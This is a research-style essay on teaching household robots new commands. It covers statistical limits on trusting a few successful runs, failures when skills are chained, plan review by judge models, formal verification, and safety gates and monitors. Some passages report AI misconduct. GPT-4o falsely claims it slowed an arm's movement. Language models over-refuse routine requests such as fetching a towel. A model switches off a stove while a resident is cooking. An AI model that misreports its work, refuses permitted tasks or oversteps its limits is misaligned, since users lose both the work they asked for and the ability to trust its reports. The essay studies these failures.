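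These participants taught names rather than sequences of steps, and all 40 in the original study were students. Their robots also got about half of the requests wrong at best, so the participants had little reason to overtrust them. The study is more useful as a warning about test data. A system that learns well from a researcher's consistent examples may do worse with a family that uses "cup" to mean three things.

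People also have ideas about teaching that most robots can't use. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Participants could suggest anything, since they didn't have to make it work. Some suggested breaking the job into parts, such as cleaning the nearest patch first, then the farthest, and leaving. Others wanted to praise good moves, slow the arm down, show the robot the right path or give it a map of the furniture.

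Some would have done nothing for a while, to let the robot become independent or to find out what it had learned. Most teaching systems can't distinguish this from a loss of interest. Hilpert and colleagues argue that experiments with live robots partly hide such preferences, because people change how they teach to suit the machine's weaknesses. The crowdworkers may have fallen back on single steps for this reason. Their behaviour shows how they coped with that system, which isn't necessarily how they would like to teach.

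### Do users still need to list the steps?

There is a good case that language models have made it unnecessary for users to break jobs into steps. A model such as Astra already contains information about how people usually tidy a kitchen, and few people are good at dividing up a job for a robot. *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration* (Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which only 35.71% of people organised their demonstrations into sub-tasks without being prompted. Woods and Seifi found that users liked making a whole request, such as swapping a knife and a spoon, when a simpler system needed what one user called "six or seven prompts". If the planner can work out the steps, users have no reason to learn the robot's primitives.

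Many people would apparently prefer to teach less. In interviews by Ayub and colleagues, the view that a robot should arrive already knowing a set of objects came up 29 times, and the opposite view 11 times. In 15 responses, interviewees asked for this set to be tailored to their needs.

The reply is that a model can know how people usually pack a lunch without knowing how this person wants it packed. Grannen and colleagues tested this with 26 people, who watched a video of an arm putting lotion, a pen and some candy in a bag. Each had 20 minutes to write a goal and teach commands that would lead the robot to do the same. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo different parts of what each person had written and counted how many of the actions it proposed matched the video:

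| Information from the user | Matching actions, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Taught commands only | 2.76 |
| Goal only | 3.88 |
| Goal and taught commands | 8.96 |

The lowest figure is to be expected, because without a goal from the user the model was told only to help with "a tabletop task", which isn't enough to infer that the user wanted a pen in a bag. The comparison between the last two rows is more relevant. Even when the model had the goal, adding the user's commands more than doubled the number of useful actions it proposed. Part of this gain may arise because one call to a taught command can cover several actions that the model would otherwise have to propose separately. GPT-4 Turbo is also far behind current models, which could probably turn the goal into a complete plan much more often.

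But better planning won't reveal preferences that the user has never expressed. The 26 participants taught 39 different behaviours under 33 names, although they had all watched the same short video. The cautious ProVox user wanted to check each grasp for a reason that a model could not have inferred from general knowledge. A model could learn such habits by watching the user or asking questions, but the user would still be teaching it.

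With a capable planner, though, the robot can propose the ordinary steps, and the user can describe only what is different in their home. For most chores, a sentence or two will probably replace the full list. Listing the steps will still make sense when the proposed plan is wrong in several places, or when the user wants the job done exactly the same way each time.

Users will also still need to teach the robot private names. One of Ayub and colleagues' participants called the red cup "Mary", the apple "Mars" and the glue "Tom", which no model could have predicted. Some people later forgot the names they had chosen. In a second session, one participant asked the robot to find Tom, and remembered that Tom was the glue when the arm pointed at it.

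## What a few successful runs show

Someone who teaches a robot to "wash the coffee mug" has usually seen it wash that mug only once or twice before relying on the command. The argument for trusting such a command less than one the robot arrived with has four premises:

1. The user has tried the taught command only a few times.
2. All the trials took place in one home, and one person gave the command.
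3. The household will use the command in other conditions, with different objects, in different light and after somebody has moved the furniture.
4. A few successes in one setting are weak evidence of how often the command fails there, and weaker evidence of how often it will fail elsewhere.

If all four are true, the taught command deserves less trust than behaviour its maker has tried many times in many places. The factory behaviour may still fail more often. Figure's robots finished only 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes. But Figure has measured that rate, while the person who taught "wash" may know only that it worked three times. A command that works 60% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of succeeding three times in a row, so after three runs it can look the same as one that works 99% of the time.

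### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a command fails with probability p on each run. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate left is

```
upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed at one run a day |
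|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 day |
| 5 | 45% | 5 days |
| 20 | 14% | 3 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 2 months |
| 299 | 1% | 10 months |

Five clean runs alone aren't enough to rule out a failure rate of 45%. A lower rate is more likely, and the user may have good reasons to expect a much lower one.

Researchers who test robots only a few times have the same problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) ran ten trials per task. At its 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten could still mean a true success rate as low as 72%, and the interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the lower limit for 20 successes out of 20 at 83.2%. Both papers use a slightly more cautious convention than the formula above.

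### Tested steps in an untested order

A manufacturer could fairly reply that these figures leave out most of the evidence. It may have already run "pick up" and "put" thousands of times, and the lesson only arranged these known steps in a new order.

This is a good reason to expect a taught command to do better than the table's worst case. But a chore is less reliable than the steps it is made of, even when those steps are reliable. In Karamcheti and colleagues' study, cooling an object and putting it away took at least 12 basic commands. If each of 12 independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, all 12 succeed only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If each succeeds 99% of the time, all 12 succeed 89% of the time. For the whole chore to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time, and showing that for a single step would take about 700 runs without a failure.

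The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently. If they tended to fail on the same occasions, such as when the camera is dirty, the chore would succeed more than 54% of the time. The multiplication also assumes that each step works as well in the middle of a chore as it did in the maker's tests, and experiments suggest that this is often false.

In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) had the policy π0.5 perform pairs of simulated skills one after the other, 640 times in all. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time on their own but only 14.2% of the time straight after another skill, mostly because the arm was starting from an unfamiliar position. Returning the arm to its usual position before the second skill raised its success rate to 82.8%.

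Most of the remaining failures came from objects the first skill had left in the way. After the robot opened the middle drawer, it failed all ten attempts to push a plate, because its arm followed the usual path and hit the drawer. Hiding the drawer from the camera images made no difference, but when the researchers closed it, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts. The open drawer had little or no effect on three of the nine skills they tried after it, so a user couldn't have predicted the problem just from knowing the drawer was open.

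*LodeStar* (2025) calls this a "hand-off" failure, where one skill ends in a state from which the next can't start. The 14.2% figure overstates the problem, since a sensible maker would reset the arm between skills. A robot that plans each movement around the obstacles it detects should also avoid the drawer. But even with a reset, the drop from 98.0% to 82.8% is large, and makers increasingly use learned policies like this one.

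Robots can do much worse on longer tasks. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot on household tasks such as making microwave popcorn. Its individual skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials (87%) from tidy starting positions, but it almost never completed a whole task. For instance, a robot may drive to a spot where it can see a can but not reach it. The driving step appears complete, but the robot can't do the next one.

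These results are worse than the failure rate of individual steps can explain. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 44% of a 12-step task on average. On the three 12-step tasks, the robot averaged 22%, 8% and 0%, even though it was allowed to retry. These figures are rough, since one person scored three videos of each task, but they are far below 44%. In their CoachSI experiments, Tao and colleagues had also found policies that were good at single skills but stalled on long tasks.

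A hand-off failure is also hard to diagnose, because the step where it appears may not be the step that caused it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes software that tried to improve a robot at household tasks, including a fridge task of about fifteen steps. The software attributed each failure to the step where it appeared, and sometimes spent many rounds repairing the wrong kind of skill. A user correcting a taught chore could easily make the same mistake.

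### A safe step in the wrong place

A step can also work as the maker tested it and still do harm. Turning on the tap is harmless over an empty sink, but may flood the kitchen if a plate is covering the drain. Tests showing that the robot can turn on the tap don't establish whether it should do so at that point in somebody's chore.

ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *HomeLoop*. Switching off the stove is the right response to a smoke alarm if a pan is about to catch fire, but the wrong one if a resident is just frying dinner. They had Gemma 4 31B, a vision-language model, control a simulated robot and the devices around it in one main house, then in ten other homes. It passed 42.0% of the tests in the other homes, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. It did something forbidden in 15 of the 174 tests in the other homes, but never in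 the main house. In seven of the eight homes where they tried the cooking task, the model switched off the stove while the resident was cooking.

A scripted program had completed all 174 tests, so the tasks were possible in every home. The comparison covers only one model and one run of each task per home, but it supports the idea that trials in a single home are weak evidence about others. This matters less to a family that never moves, although its kitchen will also change over time.

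The user may also count a run as a success when something went wrong on the way. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested policies in simulated rooms with extra objects in the robot's path. π0.5 completed 61% of the tasks, but only 48% without unsafe contact, so about a fifth of its successes included such contact. Their definition is strict, since moving another object by just over a centimetre counts. Still, a user who checks only that the mug reached the sink won't know that the robot nearly knocked over a glass. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise a widely used household benchmark because a robot can drop the chopping board on the floor and still get full marks for the vegetables.

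### Why runs at home count for less

The formula for clean runs assumes that the runs are independent, conditions stay the same and the robot doesn't change. Ordinary home use breaks all three assumptions.

Repeated runs are rarely independent, because the user tends to repeat the same situation. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had two policies fold a T-shirt with real robot arms, starting from five arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. If someone always leaves the mug beside the kettle, 20 successful runs may provide little more evidence than one. The person testing the command is often the person who taught it, so they use the same words each time and know where to put things.

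Conditions can also change in ways that matter without anyone noticing. One of the T-shirt policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues tried it eight more times from the same four, and it failed every time. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400. The researchers suspected a change in the surroundings but did not identify it. Families also rearrange their kitchens, and they have no record of earlier trials to compare new results with.

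A deployed robot changes as its parts wear and its maker updates its software. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eleven such changes, including twisted cameras, calibration errors and worn gripper pads, at five levels of severity. Across eight policies, success fell from 93.2% with an unchanged robot to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The mildest level included a camera twisted by two degrees, so small knocks may not matter much. But each test had only one fault, while an ageing robot may have several.

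Users also change the robot whenever they correct it. If somebody redefines "pick up gently", earlier runs of every chore that uses it are evidence about an older version, so the count of clean runs should restart from zero. But a user who keeps adjusting a command until it works five times in a row will eventually see five clean runs, even if the adjustments do nothing and the command fails a third of the time. The 45% bound applies only if the user decides in advance to do five runs and counts all of them.

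### Changes in camera position, lighting and wording

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how much policies depend on familiar conditions by changing one thing at a time in simulated tasks. These are the success rates for two of the ten policies they tested:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
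| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Camera position or lens | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all, so its fairly small drop after rewording doesn't show that it understood language well. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. They had mostly learned which movement went with which scene, so naming the steps wouldn't help them.

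Newer policies seem to depend more on the wording of instructions. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, rewording an instruction lowered success by six to eight points, while unfamiliar objects made almost no difference and changes to lighting or image sharpness did no harm. The new wordings were harder than most people would use at home. For example, "Put the apple on the plate" might become a request to look at both fruits and move the red one while the banana stays. A confusing instruction can also mislead a policy that follows instructions closely, so a household may get better results by keeping to the wording it taught.

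Clutter lowered success by 9 to 13 points, more than rewording did. Six extra objects caused most of that drop, and many kitchen counters hold more than that.

Camera changes remain a serious weakness. Six recent policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% success after camera changes, although the best policy averaged 85% across six kinds of change. Tests on real robots show a similar spread. *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9% success when object positions, lighting and backgrounds differed from training. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy using an improved training method succeeded in 30 of 30 trials of a laptop-lid task from an unfamiliar camera position, but in only 14 of 30 trials of a task that involved aligning headphones with a stand.

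An unchanged average can hide changes that matter to a particular user. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, repeated 80 simulated kitchen runs with the camera at a slightly different angle and everything else the same. Four runs that had succeeded now failed and four that had failed now succeeded, so the overall success rate didn't change. After such a change, a maker could reasonably report no loss of performance even though one customer's robot can no longer do a chore it used to do.

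Broader training helps. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies on real and simulated arms, and the people running the real tests didn't know which policy they were testing. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that changed conditions lowered success on most tasks, but policies trained on many tasks and then tuned for one held up better than policies trained on one task alone. Broader training should therefore make factory-built steps more reliable when conditions change, and taught commands that use those steps will benefit.

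Small drops in reliability still add up over a long chore. If a change in the kitchen lowers each step's success rate from 99% to 95%, the maker might consider that acceptable, but a 12-step chore would fail about four times as often.

### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

A lesson can also go well for the teacher and still leave the robot with poor examples to learn from. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tested this with demonstrations. They first wrote programs that demonstrated two simulated tasks, grasping an object and inserting a peg. Each set contained 30 demonstrations, and every one completed the task. In some sets the movements were consistent, while in others the path, the angle of the hand or the timing varied. The researchers trained four policies for each condition and ran each policy ten times:

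| What varied between demonstrations | Grasping | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Angle of the hand | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

Variation lowered the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average, even though nobody watching the demonstrations would have seen a single failure.

The researchers then recruited 20 people who knew nothing about robotics. Ten practised with a headset that showed the path to follow, where to grip and how fast to move, while the other ten practised just as much without these cues. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's demonstrations. With a prism-shaped block, policies from the group that had practised with cues succeeded 75% of the time, up from 14% before the practice. The other group's success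 rate went from 17% to 15%, so practice alone hadn't helped. Everyone who practised with cues improved more than anyone in the other group.

The skill also carried over to other tasks. When the robot had to put two objects into a bowl in the right order, policies from the trained group succeeded 55% of the time, while the other group's policies never succeeded. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained group still did better at teaching the robot to pick up fruit (84.6% compared with 45.6%) and to reach around an obstacle (48.5% compared with 24.5%).

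The differences are large for such a small study. But the study used one robot and one learning method, and experts had worked out in advance which movements to recommend. Another learning method might cope better with variation, or need a different kind of demonstration.

The 70-point loss doesn't apply to decomposition. A user who lists known steps doesn't supply a path or a grip angle, so there is no variation in movement to impair the robot's learning. The loss matters again when the user has to demonstrate a new movement.

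Completing a task and teaching it well are different skills here too. A person can get a mug washed by dictating steps, yet leave the robot with a definition that works only if the tap is off at the start. Short training might help people notice such conditions, and the two-month result suggests that the benefit could last. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and it is less obvious what the training should contain, because a path through the air is easier to show in a headset than an instruction like "say what must be true before you start".

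Sun and colleagues got good results from teaching with similar demonstrations, but a user who then wants to know whether the command works should vary the test runs as much as possible.

### Getting more out of a few trials

Measuring a success rate accurately takes more trials than a household will run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes about 100 real runs to get within ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a twenty-point difference between two versions of a command, such as before and after a correction, takes 57 matched pairs of runs.

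Scoring how far the robot got, not just whether it finished, can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites one comparison in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to detect showed up in 18 trials with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with sequential testing, in which the tester checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The statistics account for the repeated checking, which avoids the mistake of stopping at the first lucky streak.

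Simulation can supply some of the missing trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones and still get a valid estimate. How much the simulated runs help depends on how well they predict real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. A robot maker can build a good simulation of its own test kitchen, but doing so for every customer's kitchen will be harder.

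Graded scoring is more practical at home, because a command's decomposition already lists the steps to score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues showed its value with a policy for flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. The policy completed the whole task in only four of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Nearly all its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. A robot that kept the same kind of record for "wash" could tell its owner that it always reaches the sink but sometimes drops the mug on the way in.

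The owner can also learn more by changing the mug, its position and the time of day between trials. Ten runs without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate whether or not these conditions vary, but if every run used one mug beside one sink, the bound applies only to that mug and that sink.

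## Checking and limiting taught behaviour

A household can't run enough trials to show that a taught command is reliable, so the robot needs other checks. Users do most of the checking, even when software wrote the program, according to *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021). A user who isn't a programmer can't easily tell from a list of function calls where the robot will put a mug.

### Showing the user the steps and a simulated run

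*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes plans easier to inspect before the robot moves. The user types a task for a pair of robot arms at a table, and GPT-5.1 writes a plan with steps such as "pick" and "pour". Each step opens into smaller ones, such as moving the hand or closing the gripper. The user can play the plan in a physics simulation of the same table, then reword the request, reorder the steps or type in new positions.

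The software also runs three checks of its own. If the gripper would close too far from its object, the software uses the object's position from the camera instead. If the two arms would come too close together, it adds a movement to separate them. If an arm or its load would hit something on the way, it raises the path.

A simulated run can expose mistakes that are hard to spot in a written plan, such as a bowl that lands on the edge of a box and falls off. But each run tests only one starting scene. "Wash the mug" looks fine if the tap is off at the start, and the user won't see the robot leave the water running unless they think to start with the tap on. A simulation that doesn't model glue also won't show the mug's handle coming off.

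Schroder and colleagues had 35 people each do a kitchen task with three versions of the system. People rated their control at 3.50 out of 5 when they could see and edit every step, compared with 3.15 when the plan was hidden. Transparency ratings rose from 4.34 to 4.77 out of 7. Showing only the main steps, without letting people edit them, made no significant difference to either rating.

Task success and usability didn't differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that people can feel more in control of a robot without getting better results from it. The full version felt like more work than the one with only the main steps (37.9 compared with 29.9 out of 100), though the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. Generating a plan could take up to a minute and a half. All three versions included the simulation, so the study can't show how much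 the simulation helped.

Behaviour that passes tests in simulation can still fail on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that language models write for robots. ReSkill, one of the systems it covers, succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes, but in 62 of 80 on the real robot.

### A second model as judge

In SkillComposer, Woods and Seifi's system for turning recurring sequences into skills, one language model writes each program as a list of function calls, and a second checks it before the robot runs it. The first model starts with five primitives: get information, move to an object, move to a position, grasp and release. The second model, the judge, compares the program with the user's request and describes any problem it finds.

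If the judge approves the program, a fixed validator, written in ordinary code, checks that every function exists and has the arguments it needs. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a compiler in a similar way, returning errors to the language model until the program passes. In SkillComposer, the first model gets up to five attempts, and the user sees an error message if they all fail.

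Accepted programs run in a simulator and join a growing collection. The Stitch algorithm then searches the collection for the sequences that would shorten it most if each were replaced by a single name. SkillComposer keeps up to ten of these as reusable skills, and another language model gives each a description and a name, such as `place_object_on_plate`.

Woods and Seifi tested each part separately with 40 requests, repeating every test five times. These are some of the success rates, where 1 means that every attempt succeeded:

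| Type of request | First model alone | With judging | With reusable skills | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling one object | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Planning for a goal | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Feeding in several steps | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Judging raised success on multi-step feeding from 0.02 to 0.98, while reusable skills alone reached only 0.04. Judging helped partly because the first model mostly submitted unfinished programs, which the judge sent back. For requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the first model's programs averaged 1.5 function calls without judging and 10.4 after it. A stronger model might write the whole program on the first attempt and gain much less from a judge.

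The full system did worse than judging alone on spatial requests, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can (0.40 compared with 0.76). Standard deviations were above 0.4, so part of the difference may be luck. A reusable skill may also have led the first model to repeat a familiar sequence when the new request needed different positions.

Generating a program took about four to five times as long with judging. For spatial requests, the average rose from 12 seconds to 50. This delay may have affected the results of a study in which 12 beginners used both the full system, SkillComposer, and the first model alone. They succeeded at rearranging objects 92% of the time with SkillComposer and 50% with the first model alone. For preparing a meal, the success rate was 92% with either. But for feeding, it was 67% with SkillComposer and 75% with the first model alone.

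A difference of one person doesn't show that SkillComposer is worse at feeding. Woods and Seifi's explanation is still useful. They say the task often ended with small corrections, for which a quick response helped more than careful planning. A robot could skip the judge for small corrections like "a bit to the left" and use it for new commands.

SkillComposer's judge checks a program before it runs, so it can catch a missing step but not a grasp that slips. Judging the result of a run is harder. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that the best of 13 vision-language models scored 0.77 on a benchmark of robot attempts, where guessing would score about 0.5. When such models are wrong, they tend to label a failure as a success.

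A wrong verdict does more damage once the robot stores it. In SEAR, a benchmark where software agents practise simulated robot tasks, one agent built its own success detector from 16 attempts. The detector then reported 699 successes, 91% of them wrong, and the agent saved these verdicts as facts. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

### Testing the movement

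Even a program with the right steps can produce a dangerous movement. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) runs each program in simulation and applies up to five fixed tests to the arm's path. The tests check the arm's speed, its distance from objects, the space it sweeps through, whether it moves fast in the direction the gripper's fingers point, and whether it could trap a hand. If the program fails a test, the user can press a button that sends the problem to GPT-4o, which rewrites the program.

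Putting the same rules in GPT-4o's prompt worked less well. The model often wrote that it had reduced the speed even though the movement was still too fast. Programs written this way averaged 6.3 out of 10 over three tasks, compared with 7.7 for programs revised after the separate tests. Neither approach reliably removed the places where a hand could get trapped.

In a study with 18 people, those who had the tests wrote higher-scoring programs for the two easier tasks (6.8 compared with 5.6, and 6.7 compared with 5.4). The gain on the hardest task wasn't significant. The scores came from the same five tests, so one group could see how its programs would be scored while it worked. The results show that people can use such feedback to fix the faults it measures, but not whether the programs improved in other ways.

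Some participants also trusted the fixes too readily. One kept pressing the button without studying the changes. Another got stuck because the fixes steered the arm away from an object when the obvious solution was to go over it. Participants could choose which tests to run, and one wasn't concerned about joint speed because they assumed the robot would be behind a barrier. A home has no such barrier, so the user shouldn't be able to switch off the joint speed test there.

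### Proving that a program follows a rule

A simulation shows one run at a time. Formal verification examines every run that is possible in a model of the program and its surroundings, but it needs an exact rule. For example, "never carry a hot pan while a person is within one metre" becomes

```
G ¬(carrying_hot_pan ∧ person_within_1m)
```

This is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Other operators are F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until". In *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018) use these operators to check conversations that people design for a robot. For instance, their rule `F Farewell` requires the robot to say goodbye at some point.

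Suppose a user has taught this command:

```
bring the pan =
    pick up the pan
    drive to the table
    put the pan on the table
```

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) convert a program like this into a graph of its steps. They pair each step with every possible set of sensor readings, and allow any readings to follow any others. Here the readings are whether the pan is hot and whether somebody is near, so three steps give 12 combinations. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs, looks for a path that breaks the rule. It finds one where the robot picks up a hot pan with nobody near, and then someone walks up while the robot is driving.

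No change to the program can rule this out, because the robot doesn't control the person. The rule has to be about the robot's response:

```
G ((holding_hot_pan ∧ person_within_1m) → ¬driving)
```

The arrow means "implies", so the robot must not drive while it holds a hot pan and somebody is within a metre. The command passes if it checks for people before each short stretch of driving and waits when someone is near.

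Alternatively, an engineer can keep the original rule and assume that people stay out of the way, but then the proof doesn't cover a child who runs in. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes methods that treat people as opponents, to prepare for the worst case, and others that treat them as partners or as unpredictable. Porfirio and colleagues assume that nobody keeps the robot waiting forever, since they couldn't otherwise prove that the robot ever says goodbye.

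Even a correct proof guarantees the robot's behaviour only as far as the model matches the kitchen. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) lists three things such a guarantee depends on: the translation of the instruction into logic, the matching of its words to real objects, and the model of the robot's actions. The robot also has to detect whether the pan is hot, which an ordinary camera can't do. And if "drive" is a single three-second step, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover more than four metres before the next check.

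Translation can go wrong without any visible sign. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a test in which GPT-4o translated plain-language descriptions into formal planning problems. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems, but only 24.8% matched their descriptions. Current models probably do much better, but a householder still couldn't tell from reading a formula whether it was correct.

Verification also gets harder as the model includes more of the home. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 facts give over a million combinations for every step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to model checking at a realistic scale.

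Yang and colleagues try to avoid it by checking programs separately. They present a proof that verified programs remain safe when run one after another, as long as the switch between them doesn't break a rule. This method would suit taught commands, which people often build from earlier ones. It works for rules about a single moment, such as the pan rule.

The theorem does not seem to hold for rules that depend on what happened earlier. Suppose that after touching raw chicken, the robot must wash its gripper before touching anything else. "Put the chicken in the oven" and "set the table" each follow this rule on their own. If the robot sets the table right after putting the chicken in the oven, the switch between commands breaks no rule because the robot first drives to the cupboard, but it then picks up a plate with a dirty gripper. For rules like this, the software has to check the whole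 chore.

Porfirio and colleagues tested whether verification helps people find their own mistakes. Nine students with some programming experience designed a conversation for a robot at the entrance to a university building. Five got feedback in plain English, such as a message that the conversation didn't end with a farewell, and the other four checked their designs by hand. After adjusting for the complexity of the design, the difference between the number of errors people thought they had made and the actual number was 0.13 with feedback and 0.31 without. The group with feedback didn't find or fix errors significantly faster. The study was small, and the researchers had written the rules the designs were checked against in advance. For a home robot, the manufacturer would presumably have to write them.

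### Refusing a command or asking about it

A user may also teach or give a command that the robot shouldn't carry out. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate to catch these. A language model lists the hazards in a command, taking into account the room and the person the robot is serving. The software matches each hazard to a template that the researchers wrote based on the safety standard for personal care robots. Following fixed rules, the robot then refuses if it can't prevent a severe hazard, asks for any important information that is missing, and otherwise goes ahead under a set of conditions that the researchers call a contract.

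A contract has three kinds of condition. A guard might require the table to be clear before the robot picks up the pan. An invariant might require the robot to stay a metre from people throughout the task, and an abort condition might stop it if somebody touches its arm. Before the robot moves, the software checks each step of the plan against the contract, keeping track of which objects are hot or sharp and how close people are.

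Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard:

| System | Safe commands allowed | Unsafe commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

The two language models blocked every unsafe command, but they also blocked routine ones such as fetching a towel. SafeGate blocked only six of the 83 safe commands, asking about four and refusing two. On ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask, SafeGate asked only 28.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

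SafeGate allowed none of the 100 unsafe commands in its test, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. It could be higher for commands unlike those tested. RoboGuard's results depended heavily on the test. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% when attackers tried to trick a robot into harmful behaviour. Yet it allowed 39% of the unsafe commands in the test used for SafeGate. In a separate simulated test, it authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, and Obi and colleagues report that its rules failed entirely when the danger came from missing information or from what would happen afterwards.

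If a hazard has no template, SafeGate prompts the user to create one. This keeps the robot from ignoring a danger it has identified, but it leaves an untrained person to write a safety rule. The household therefore also has to decide who may write one.

### Limits that no lesson can change

Limits on speed, force and area are most dependable in the robot's lowest layer, where teaching can't change them. If the controllers cap the hand's speed at half a metre per second, teaching the robot to "wash quickly" won't make the hand move faster than that. Such limits are also easier to define than the intent behind a new instruction, as the survey by Li and colleagues points out, provided the robot measures its position and speed accurately.

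The survey's example of an area limit is DroneServer, which checks every command that a language model sends to a drone. In 110 simulated trials designed to make the drone leave its permitted zone, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, more than half of the total.

More detailed restrictions can help too. LEASH puts three checks around a planner: one on the task, one on each action, and one just before the robot pours something or opens its gripper. On 92 simulated tasks, it lowered the rate of harm from 11.23% to zero with GPT-6 Astra, and from 61.23% to 12.68% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The robot also completed more tasks safely. But a separate model scores all three checks, so they aren't fixed limits in the way a speed cap is.

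Limits on speed and grip force don't prevent a robot from doing the wrong task, such as washing a laptop. They can also block useful work. The sandwich robot's safety software, for example, stopped the arm when a blade hit the chopping board. Raising the force limit for cutting would solve that problem, but the manufacturer should make the change, after testing it with knives, because a limit that a lesson could raise wouldn't protect anyone from a bad lesson.

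### Monitors that stop the robot

Some dangers appear only while the robot is working. SafeGate's monitor checks the contract before and after each action and stops the robot if a condition fails. The planner can't override the stop, because the monitor then rejects every further action. Obi and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot but describe the results only in general terms, so the strong figures for SafeGate apply to its decisions before execution.

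Checking between actions is too slow for the pan. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.4. If the robot takes half a second to notice them and stop, the gap shrinks by almost a metre. To be standing still when the person is a metre away, the robot has to start reacting when they are about two metres away, so it has to keep checking as it drives.

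Predicting a rule violation gives the robot more time to respond. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later if it continues on its current course. Without monitoring, the household agent in the paper's tests broke a rule in 40.63% of runs. The prediction adds only milliseconds, but it relies on a model learned from earlier behaviour, and a newly taught command has almost no earlier behaviour to learn from.

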